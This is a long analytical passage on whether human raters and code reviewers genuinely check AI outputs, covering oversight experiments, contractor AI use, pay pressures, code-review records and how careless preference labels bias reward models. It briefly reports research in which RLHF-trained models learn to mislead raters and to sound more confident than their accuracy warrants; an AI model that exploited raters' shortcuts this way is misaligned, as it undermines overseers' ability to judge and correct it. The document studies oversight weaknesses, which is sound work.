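The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, and people would get more of the harder questions wrong however carefully they questioned the model. The pattern also did not appear on the other test, QuALITY, which asked about long stories that participants had no time to finish reading. Recchia and colleagues point out that the strategy would have been of little use there because people seldom knew the answer themselves.

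The same strategy could explain why the Google raters followed the AI's verdicts. If they had copied the AI on 30% of sentences instead of guessing, their accuracy would have risen 15 points when the AI was right and fallen 15 points when it was wrong, which is close to what happened. Some raters may instead have read the AI's reasoning carefully and found it convincing, and this would produce similar figures.

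If the AI had been right on 95% of the sentences instead of 60.5%, this amount of copying would have raised average accuracy by 13.5 points. AI help would have looked very successful, even though raters would have been just as likely to accept a mistake. So an improvement over unaided people doesn't by itself show that an oversight method makes people scrutinize the AI.

The choice of comparison also matters for debate. In several experiments, judges who saw a debate did better than judges who heard from a single AI consultant. The researchers had told the consultant which answer to defend, and that answer was wrong half the time, so a judge who always trusted the consultant would score only 50%. In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it considers correct, so a judge who always trusts it is as accurate as the AI. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight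 method helped human judges more than open consultancy with a leading model.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

Recchia and colleagues also ran two new experiments. In the first, 192 people on Prolific answered difficult two-option questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people who used it were right only 69% of the time. People who also read an AI-written argument for each option reached 73%, which is not clearly different from the model alone.

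The researchers then tried to give people better conditions for checking. They recruited 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question:

1. The participant estimated the probability that each of the two options was correct.
2. The participant read GPT-4's answer and argument, knowing that its answers were correct most of the time but not always. Half of the participants also saw six AI-written questions to guide their research.
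3. The participant gave a new estimate, searched the web for about 20 minutes without using AI, and then gave a final one.

GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. After their research, participants without the guidance answered 74% correctly and those with it 73%. Anyone who had accepted all of GPT-4's answers would have scored at least as well and saved about 16 hours of work.

This experiment separates effort from successful checking better than most. Participants had time and instructions to verify the answers, but their research did not make them more accurate than the AI they were checking. Lack of ability is a likely reason, since few people can learn enough surgery or Lojban in 20 minutes to correct GPT-4. The guidance was also poor. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a layperson towards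 the right answer.

Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when the answers were wrong. Some explained in written comments that they had found nothing that contradicted the AI and took this as evidence that it was right. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes.

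Some increase in confidence would be reasonable, however. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and a search turns up contrary evidence for one wrong answer in five and for none of the right ones. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the answer is right is

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75+0.25\times0.8}=79\%.$$

An unbiased person would therefore become slightly more confident after most searches, including most of those where the AI was wrong. Participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so their research had some value. Evidence of bias would have to show that they treated weak searches as strong ones, becoming more confident than their searches justified.

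Approval after an unsuccessful search can be misleading even when the rater has worked hard. A manager may trust a verdict backed by 20 minutes of research much more than one given in a minute, but in this experiment the research did not improve accuracy.

### Suggested labels

Raters may also see an AI's suggestion before they have formed an opinion. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) studied this with 410 Prolific workers. They read short excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston and marked which themes each one mentioned, such as vaccine hesitancy or the cost of housing. Some workers saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Meta's Llama 3.1, either as a list or already highlighted in the form.

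The suggestions did not save time. On the New York excerpts, workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions, 78 seconds with a list of suggestions from GPT-4, and 66 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions when the software had highlighted the labels. The comparison with unaided workers is unfair because workers with suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. Both formats included this extra question, so highlighted suggestions were probably faster to use than listed ones.

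Workers who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. They failed simple checks of understanding about as often as workers without suggestions, so they had not stopped paying attention altogether. But they often adopted the suggested labels, which changed the overall distribution of labels. Workers found the suggestions about as helpful whether or not they were told that the suggestions came from AI.

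These labels had no single right answer, so the suggestions may have reminded workers of themes they would otherwise have overlooked. The shift is still a problem for anyone who uses the labels to evaluate AI. Schroeder and colleagues found that models scored significantly higher when graded against labels people produced with AI suggestions. A majority vote among five workers doesn't remove this effect, because the same suggestion influences all five.

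### Better labels, or labels closer to the AI's

A similar question arises about preference labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, describe how the AI company Skywork prepared 26 million pairs of answers for training reward models. They compare three ways of labeling pairs by how often each agrees with human judgment:

| Source of the labels | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
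|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People alone | 81% | 76% |
| AI models, people and retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

The 93% in the last row may measure how well AI models follow human examples, rather than how well people check answers with AI help. In Skywork's process, "retrieved examples" are similar pairs that people have already labeled, which an AI model sees before it labels a new pair.

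The comparison could also favor the combined method because of how Skywork makes its most trusted human labels. Its annotators follow AI-written guidelines for each pair, which they can correct, and may consult search engines and leading AI models. If labels like these were the standard, the combined method would share examples and AI influence with it, while people working alone would not. A careful person could then be marked wrong despite having a good reason to disagree.

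Another of Skywork's experiments avoids this problem by training reward models on the labels and testing them on outside benchmarks. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average score from 71.0 to 71.4. From the same starting point, labels made with AI-written descriptions and guidelines raised it to 72.1, and labels made with the full procedure, which included search engines and AI assistants, raised it to 74.2. The three versions used different pairs, and the researchers had found differences of up to 0.6 points between these sets beforehand, which is more than the gain from unaided labeling but much less than the gain from the full procedure.

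This is the best evidence in these studies that tools improve preference labels, but the procedure also made checking compulsory. Annotators had to use a search engine to check factual claims and an AI model to run code. The rules forbade them to leave the whole judgment to an AI. The improvement may therefore come as much from requiring checks as from making them easier. A company that supplied the same tools but made them optional could get a smaller benefit.

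### Asking judges to name the error

An experiment can distinguish checking from copying more directly by asking judges whether an answer is wrong and, if so, what the error is. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides long solutions for such tests, covering problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. Experts have marked the solutions as correct or flawed and, for most of the flawed ones, identified the error.

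The researchers tested AI models and human experts on both tasks, without assistants. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. A score based only on verdicts would not have shown this difference.

If the AI critic has already named an error, asking judges to identify it doesn't show whether they checked the verdict, because they can copy the critic's explanation too. A better test would include critiques that reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, a critic might correctly call a brief flawed but blame a revenue figure that is right, when the error is in the operating margin. Judges who clear the revenue figure and find the margin error have checked the verdict, while those who repeat the complaint about revenue have not, even though their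 verdict is right.

FindTheFlaws includes about 300 arguments about computer programs. Each correctly classifies a program as right or wrong but gives faulty reasons. The best AI model identified the problem in 40% of them, and the human experts in 26%. The experts often disagreed with one another about what the problem was.

At that level of difficulty, a judge who doesn't name the error may have tried hard and failed to find it. To measure effort, researchers would need errors that the same judges reliably find when they have to look. They could then give the judges a misleading critique and see how many still look for the error.

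## Reports and records from paid rating and code review

In experiments, researchers choose the errors, the pay and the time available. In ordinary work, nobody knows how many errors there were, so the evidence about effort is less direct. For paid rating, the evidence comes mostly from leaked documents and interviews with workers. Code review leaves better records, because software teams log who approved each change and what they wrote about it.

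### Raters who use AI to rate AI

OpenAI pays outside contractors to judge ChatGPT's replies to real users. According to Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the news site 404 Media, the contractor reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several replies. Eight days later, Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do such work.

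For the second article, Cox obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors on various OpenAI projects. According to one document, these projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the three said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said that in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught. One contractor admitted using AI and showed Cox what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

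Some contractors check other contractors' work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive words, many em dashes and very fast completion. Their instructions forbid them to use AI detectors, which the company considers unreliable, or to tell the people they check what made them suspicious.

Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. In January 2026, a Mercor spokeswoman had already acknowledged that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*.

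Mercor confirms that some contractors use AI, so the contractors' central claim is solid. How often this happens is much less clear, because neither the documents nor the interviews give the number of contractors removed for it or the share of AI users who go undetected. Suppose the company has removed 200 of a project's 10,000 contractors for using AI. The total who used it would be about 220 if the company's checks catch nine in ten users, but 2,000 if they catch only one in ten.

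The checks also suit some tasks better than others. A written critique may contain phrases that look like a chatbot's, but a rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better and clicks on its choice leaves no text to examine. Unusual speed could still reveal the chatbot use, though raters could hide their speed by waiting before clicking.

AI use is also an imperfect sign of low effort. A contractor could check every claim in a reply and still break the rules by having a chatbot tidy up the critique, while another could follow the rules but only skim the reply and write a vague critique. The removals therefore show how companies enforced a rule about tools, and companies would need other evidence to find out who had checked the replies.

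Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies and admitted either choosing answers at random without paying attention or deliberately choosing the worst one. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* also quotes the contractor as doubting that such ratings make much difference, since hundreds of other people rate the same kind of material.

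Only the random choices are clearly low effort. A rater who picks the worst answer on purpose has to read the answers well enough to rank them, so this saboteur may be doing most of the work of rating. One anonymous admission shows that a rater can behave this way and keep getting paid, at least for a while. It can't be used to estimate reliably how many others do the same, because people who rate at random have good reason to keep quiet, and those who contact a reporter are not a random sample of raters.

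### Estimates from crowdwork platforms

Researchers can estimate how often workers use AI by giving them a task and examining everything they submit. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, summarized abstracts of medical research papers. The researchers recorded keystrokes and ran the summaries through a classifier they had built to recognize AI-written text. They used both to estimate that workers had used a language model for 33–46% of the summaries.

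Neither kind of evidence is conclusive alone. A worker who pastes in a summary may have written it in another program, and a classifier makes mistakes in both directions. But researchers who know how often it makes them can correct for them when they estimate the share for a whole group. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of AI-written texts, wrongly flags 10% of human ones, and flags 40% of all the texts in a batch. The share written with AI is then

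$$\frac{0.40-0.10}{0.90-0.10}=37.5\%.$$

A flag from the same classifier would be a poor reason to dismiss a rater. If 50 of 1,000 raters used AI, it would flag 45 of them along with 95 who had not, so about two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. This may be why OpenAI's contractors have to judge an overall pattern instead of running a detector.

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) later estimated that workers who received no instructions about AI used it for about 30% of summaries. Asking them not to use it and making it harder to use, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but resembled each other. Summaries from workers who were asked not to use AI contained fewer of the keywords that carried essential information. A ban can therefore make individual answers worse, even though the buyer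 needs it to get independent human opinions.

Both estimates are from 2023 and cover writing tasks. A preference label takes one click, so a chatbot saves a rater little writing, but reading is most of the work on a long report, and a chatbot would save nearly all of that reading. Models have also improved a great deal since 2023, while companies such as Mercor now forbid AI use and monitor their workers. It is therefore unclear whether a third of today's preference labels come from chatbots, and the share could be large despite the bans.

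### Raters outside their expertise

Some bad labels result from the instructions raters receive. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* described a rule change at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company whose workers evaluate Google's Gemini chatbot. TechCrunch, which had seen internal guidance, first reported the change. Raters could previously skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or math. Under the new guidance, they were not to skip prompts that required specialized knowledge, but were to rate the parts they understood and note their lack of expertise. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or if it contained harmful content that required special consent.

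Google replied that raters also assess style and format. It said their ratings help it measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its algorithms. A spokesperson added that the new wording would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters would judge only the parts they understood.

This is mainly a problem of ability, as it probably was for the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers. But the old rule let raters use their time where it could help, and the company could tell from a skipped prompt that it needed a specialist.

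Google's defense depends on whether its analysts read the notes. If they do, they can keep a rater's opinion of the formatting and discard the opinion of the facts. If they keep only the overall winner of each comparison, they can't tell a judgment about formatting from a judgment about the whole answer. Ratings that never enter training can also matter indirectly, if developers use them to decide which version of a model is better.

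### Time limits and pay

Complaints about rushed rating go back at least to Bard, Gemini's predecessor. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, citing Bloomberg, reported that contractors earned as little as $14 an hour reviewing Bard's answers at "breakneck speeds".

Recent reports describe similar pressure on better-qualified workers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes the experience of Victoria (not her real name), a communications expert who evaluated AI outputs for a leading lab through a recruiting company. Soon after she started, the client sharply reduced the time allowed for each task, and workers who exceeded the limit lost their pay for that task. The number of workers on the project also tripled, so they had to compete for tasks.

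Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), a summary of an essay by the Yale researcher Julián Posada, describes the journalist Josh Dzieza's interviews with more than 30 people who work for platforms that train AI. Nearly all reported growing demands, less time per task and falling pay. One designer earned $21 an hour labeling videos for Meta until the project ended. Days later, the same work reappeared under another name at $16 an hour.

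A rule like the one on Victoria's project can make a thorough check very expensive for the rater. If a task pays $50 an hour for up to 30 minutes, and a rater needs 40 minutes to trace the figures in a report, the rater earns $25 by stopping at 30 minutes but nothing by finishing the check. Paying per task has a similar but milder effect. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) reports that platforms such as Scale AI's Outlier pay this way. At $15 a task, a rater who takes 20 minutes earns $45 an hour and one who takes 40 earns $22.50, unless a test or audit rewards the slower work.

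Hourly pay removes the reason to rush, but companies then have to monitor the work. Mint reports that Mercor's contractors must install time-tracking software to make sure that they are working and not using AI to cut corners. According to Infobae, a lawsuit in Texas alleges that Mercor monitors workers' screens and deducted hours before paying them. Screen records could be excellent evidence of effort because they might show whether a rater opened a source before judging a claim, but none of these reports contains them.

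High pay might make raters more careful by giving them more to lose. Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for US doctors to evaluate AI answers, though its top rate for work in Tagalog in the Philippines is $7.50. But under its terms, Outlier can close an account immediately for any reason. Raters who expect to lose the work soon, however well they do it, have less to lose by being careless.

Google's raters also complained of insecurity in 2025, when more than 200 contractors lost their jobs. Workers told WIRED that these conditions hurt morale and made it harder to do the job well (the article appears in RecentlyHeard's *Hundreds Of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*). Internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using the raters' work to train an AI system that could replace them. According to Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors*,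 Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors are responsible for working conditions because they are the employers.

Most of this testimony comes from people with a grievance, and some of them are suing or trying to form a union. The companies have an interest too. Mercor, for example, sells human judgment and would lose customers if those customers thought its raters were passing on a chatbot's opinions. Still, more than 30 separate interviews are reasonable evidence that many workers have less time per task than before. They are weaker evidence that labels have become less accurate, because practiced raters may need less time, and nobody compared the same raters' accuracy before and after their time was cut.

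### What code reviewers say they check

Programmers who review code have a stronger personal reason to be careful, because they may have to repair or maintain whatever they approve. They usually review a colleague's proposed change, called a pull request, before it is merged into the main version of the program.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each person answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes. When asked how they verify complicated logic, 52.6% said they would trust a human author's reasoning, while 15.0% said they would trust AI output if the tests passed.

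One of these options is about a person's reasoning, while the other is about a finished output and adds a condition about tests, so some of the gap may come from the wording. But answers to more closely matched questions also suggest greater caution about AI-written code.

| What reviewers reported | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Run or inspect tests to verify complicated logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
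| Rewrite some of the logic to verify it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Step through the logic mentally | 56.4% | 46.2% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block a change if a doubt remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |

This counts against the idea that programmers approve AI code with little checking because they assume it is right, but it doesn't show that they put more work into reviewing it. Respondents chose about three ways of verifying complicated logic for both human-written code (3.03) and AI-written code (2.90). They also ranked eight review activities by the time they take, and running the code ranked higher for AI-written changes. But a ranking only shows how people divide their time, so it would be the same if they spent half as long on every activity.

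Respondents said they relied more on their own reasoning when approving AI-written code, yet fewer said they stepped through its logic mentally. They may reason by running tests and rewriting code instead. Alternatively, the first answer may describe the standard they think they should meet, while the second describes what they do.

The sample may also favor careful reviewers. Rahman and colleagues collected about 3,900 developers' email addresses, also advertised the survey on LinkedIn, and received 261 responses, so fewer than 7% of the developers on the email list responded. Developers who volunteer for a survey on reviewing AI code probably care more than most about reviewing it well.

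Experiments on actual decisions give less consistent results. Rahman and colleagues cite one by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labeled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but more complex code led them to accept more incorrect revisions. In a study of 28 participants by Tang and colleagues, knowing that code came from a language model increased some kinds of checking and improved performance. Reviewers may therefore distrust AI code and check it differently, but still approve faulty changes when the code is hard to follow.

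### Review records from one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the last month, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. The company labeled about 90% of them as written by AI.

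The company had also hired more people, so its total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, leaving each with about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

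Falling shares hide what happened to the amount of reviewing. The table applies them to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

By these approximate counts, the company had more reviewers than before, and they commented on more pull requests in total and slightly more per reviewer. He and colleagues found that the median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

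The result is close to what Gan's formula predicts when reviewers' capacity grows more slowly than output. If each reviewer can comment on a fixed number of pull requests, having 1.5 times as many reviewers and 3.1 times as many pull requests would reduce the share with comments from 39% to 19%, and the actual figure was 21%. The formula does not predict the extra approvals without comment, which may have come from people who had too much to review and approved quickly.

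Reviewers did not pay less attention to AI-written code than to other code. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. AI-written pull requests were about as likely as others to receive a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge or rejection. These results fit the survey's description of reviewers as wary. But the 20% increase is in calendar time, which includes nights, meetings and waiting, so it doesn't show that anyone spent longer reading the code.

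Managers also made some of these choices. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. If no human examined a change because of this policy, that is not evidence that an individual reviewer was careless.

### Why steady revert rates prove little

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo merged changes, fell slightly. The share that merged stayed fairly steady, slipping from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because the company would probably have had more reverts if reviewers had let through a lot more obviously broken code.

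However, reverts don't measure how thorough the reviews were. Programmers revert a change only when someone notices a fault and decides that undoing the whole change is best. They often write a fix instead, and a security hole or badly organized code may cause no trouble for months. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They had no access to the company's issue tracker and could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones from AI-written code.

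He and colleagues looked for signs of the second possibility by checking what developers did after their changes were merged. Developers whose changes were AI-written were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests they were simply busier. The test would miss faults that a colleague repaired or that nobody found within two weeks, the longest period the researchers examined.

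Fast growth also makes the revert share look lower than it is. Suppose programmers eventually revert 2% of changes, always two months after merging them. If the number of pull requests grows by 9% a month (roughly this company's average), this month's reverts come from a smaller batch two months ago and make up only 1.7% of the current total. The estimated number of reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, more slowly than the number of pull requests.

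Better code could also have made up for weaker review. If 10% of changes originally had a serious fault and reviewers caught 80% of those, 2% of changes would have shipped with one. If only 4% had a serious fault later and reviewers caught half, the rate would still be 2%. In Lijo's model, something like this happens when careful people relax because a system has improved, and the lighter review would then be reasonable. The company's records cannot show whether this happened or whether review declined in a way that has not yet caused visible trouble.

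### Approvals without comment and vendors' figures

A high approval rate doesn't show that reviewers are careless, because a careful reviewer approves most changes if most of them are good. If 5% of changes are faulty and a reviewer catches 90% of those, the reviewer approves 95.5% of all changes, compared with 100% for someone who approves everything. If only 1% are faulty, the careful reviewer approves 99.1%, and it would take a long record to tell the two reviewers apart. The number of comments is not a much better measure, because a remark about a variable's name counts as much as the discovery of a serious bug.

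A company could learn more by having independent programmers recheck a random sample of approved changes. If changes approved without comments contained no more faults than those with comments, the lack of comments would be less worrying. The programmers would need enough time to find subtle faults, and the company would have to account for reviewers' tendency to comment on harder changes.

Records from other projects are mixed. A paper by He and colleagues cites studies in which pull requests from AI agents merge faster than human ones but are accepted less often. Rahman and colleagues cite studies in which many agent-written pull requests receive no human review, and one in which AI-written code goes through more rounds of review. Agents may receive easier tasks on some projects, and a fast merge could result from a simple change, an automatic approval or a hurried reviewer.

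Companies that sell coding tools can collect review data from far more teams than academic researchers usually can, but they have a commercial interest in the results. High acceptance rates make a coding agent look reliable, and evidence that human reviewers cannot keep up helps sell automated review. A company could publish accurate figures and still choose the measure that favors its product.

The study by He and colleagues is more independent, since the company they studied supplied data but took no part in the analysis or writing. But the company offers AI features in its own products, had committed to a productivity target, and did not limit staff spending on AI tools, so its experience may not be typical. Its data are also private, so other researchers cannot check whether the reviewers who approved changes without comment had read them.

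## What careless labels do to preference data and trained models

The effect of careless preference labels on a trained model depends on how raters choose when they don't check. Raters who choose at random, as one contractor admitted doing, add noise to the data. Raters who share a shortcut, such as choosing the longer or more confident answer, bias the reward model towards such answers.

### Labels chosen at random

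Suppose careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, but 30% of the labels are coin flips. A then wins 78% of the labels (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5), and in the Bradley-Terry model the gap between the two answers' scores falls from 2.20 to 1.27. A still gets the higher score, and the developer can make up for much of the lost signal by buying more labels. When two answers are close in quality, the developer needs about twice as many labels to be equally sure which one raters prefer.

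Random labels shrink large differences between answers more than small ones. If 30% of labels are random, even an answer that careful raters always prefer will win only about 85% of the time. Suppose careful raters would prefer a good answer to one with an ordinary flaw 95% of the time, and to one with a dangerous error 99.9% of the time. In log-odds, those gaps are 2.94 and 6.91, but the random labels reduce them to 1.48 and 1.73, so the dangerous error looks only slightly worse than the ordinary flaw.

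Liu and colleagues' paper on gold questions also describes a milder kind of carelessness, which multiplies every gap by a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying by 0.58 also turns a 90% preference into 78%, but it turns 99.9% into 98% instead of 85%. This kind of rater makes more mistakes on close pairs but still gets nearly all the obvious ones right.

Random labels can even reverse a trade-off if raters guess more often about some qualities than others. Suppose careful raters would prefer an accurate answer to an inaccurate one 90% of the time, and a friendly answer to a curt one 70% of the time. In log-odds, these gaps are 2.20 and 0.85, so accuracy should outweigh friendliness. But raters can see in seconds whether an answer is friendly, while checking its accuracy might take an hour. If they guess at random on 70% of the pairs that differ in accuracy, the accuracy gap falls to 0.49. A reward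 model that simply added the two qualities would then score a friendly wrong answer above a curt right one.

### Labels that follow a shared shortcut

Suppose 40% of raters check the answers and always choose the right one, while the other 60% choose whichever answer sounds more confident. When the more confident answer is wrong, 60% of the labels favor it.

The dataset may still look good, because confidence is often a reasonable guide to correctness. If the more confident answer is right in 70% of pairs, the right answer gets 82% of the labels. But the more confident answer gets 88%, so confidence predicts the labels better than correctness does. A reward model trained on these labels would probably give confidence more weight than correctness. Reinforcement learning would then make the model's answers sound more confident. Once all the answers sound confident, confidence no longer helps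 anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether people use this shortcut. They gave several language models hidden instructions to answer in an assertive or a hesitant tone. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The crowdworkers missed some factual errors at every level of assertiveness, but missed more in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in hesitant answers than in answers with an ordinary tone, while the researchers found fewer in the hesitant ones.

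In a related experiment, the researchers included some answers to a different request, and raters scored these lower more than 97% of the time. This shows that they read the answers, but they could pass this check without looking up any facts. Raters agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, on a scale that corrects for chance), which the researchers attribute to the effort of checking facts. But the researchers did not vary how much effort checking took, so some raters may have lacked the knowledge to spot the errors.

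A separate group of raters gave each answer an overall score. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. In the experiment on tone, scores rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). Llama 2, the only model known to have had extensive RLHF training, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. That fits the idea that training on human preferences rewards confidence, but one model from 2023 is weak evidence.

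### What extra raters can fix

Adding raters cancels out random errors but not shared ones. The table gives the chance that a majority vote picks the better answer, using the 78% from the coin-flip example and the 40% from pairs where the confident answer is wrong.

| Raters per pair | 30% of labels are coin flips | 60% of raters choose the confident wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 40% |
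| 5 | 93% | 32% |
| 15 | 99% | 21% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% |

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes research at Google on how many raters each item needs. The researchers simulated tests that compare two AI models against human ratings, using data on subjective questions such as whether a comment is toxic. They varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500. The usual one to five raters per item were often too few, and reliable results often required more than ten.

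When the budget is fixed, adding items generally helps more than adding raters if the developer wants to know how often a model matches the majority verdict. Capturing the range of opinion requires more raters per item. With the right balance of items and raters, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough.

In this research, a result is reliable if another team would get it again, and the human ratings are the standard of comparison. By that definition, a crowd that always prefers confident answers would produce very reliable results. The simulations also cover benchmarks rather than training. In training, a reward model combines evidence from many similar pairs, so one label on each of many pairs can average out random mistakes much as several labels on one pair would, but single labels don't show where raters disagree.

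### Disagreement and error

How often raters disagree does not alone show how many labels are wrong, because the same level of disagreement can have very different causes. Suppose two raters agree on 70% of pairs. If every pair has a right answer and the raters judge independently and equally well, each could be right 82% of the time, which makes 18% of the labels wrong. If people are unanimous on 40% of pairs and evenly divided by taste on the rest, two raters also agree 70% of the time, but none of the labels is wrong. If a misleading shortcut leads each rater to the wrong answer 82% of the time, they again agree on 70% of pairs.

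*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined the causes of 100 random disagreements from each of two preference datasets. Raters disagreed about how long an answer should be, how to organize it, and whether and how a model should refuse a request. For some requests, the choice of answer was a matter of taste. One careful rater may want a brief answer and another a detailed one, so a preference for length is not always a sign of carelessness.

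To measure how often raters are wrong, researchers need reference answers that don't come from the raters themselves, and the error rates they find vary with the task. In the Google DeepMind experiments on fact-checking, unaided raters misjudged about a quarter of the sentences. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), raters who had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story were wrong more than 40% of the time. A developer could not assume that either rate would hold for a different task or time limit.

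### Raters who contradict themselves

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compare scores that the same person gave to similar items, and argue that many labels do not record a preference at all. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

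The study uses two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored a chatbot's replies in conversation. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to an AI were on a scale from 0 to 100. This dataset covers prompts instead of model responses, and all its raters were in the US, as *PluriHarms* (2026) acknowledges, so its ratings are not typical preference labels.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in which one person gave similar items scores at least 15 points apart. They report this for 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM, but a later check with the same thresholds gives 55% of about 44,000 pairs. They do not explain the difference, so it is unclear how common this inconsistency is in PRISM.

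One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored two nearly identical requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and 0. For the three pairs of requests in PluriHarms that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of the paired scores were more than 30 points apart.

The researchers also grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or harm to children, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts that person had rated. In the study's best-known result, removing people with high variation by this measure reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. People with low variation also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average.

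People can vary a lot on this measure without contradicting themselves, because the prompts within a theme differ. One person might give five prompts about privacy a score of 90 each. Another might read them closely, decide that some are harmless, and give scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The second person would probably look less consistent and rate the prompts as less harmful on average, although they may have put in more effort.

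The 18.6% figure is also hard to match with the study's details. The researchers simulated votes with five raters per prompt. Compared with a vote drawn from all raters, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 changes are about 11%, while the two counts together make 18.7%. The 18.6% figure may therefore combine both comparisons. These prompts have no known right answer, so a changed verdict is not necessarily a better one.

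Low effort could explain some of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that it also occurs among people who passed attention checks, and that it depends on the wording and content of the item. The first point is weak because Hosking's raters easily passed an attention check and still missed factual errors. On the second, large differences were rare on two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives (5%) and common on the two pairs with technical language (22% and 24%). This pattern doesn't settle the question either, because technical language would cause trouble both for raters who skim and for careful raters who don't know the terms.

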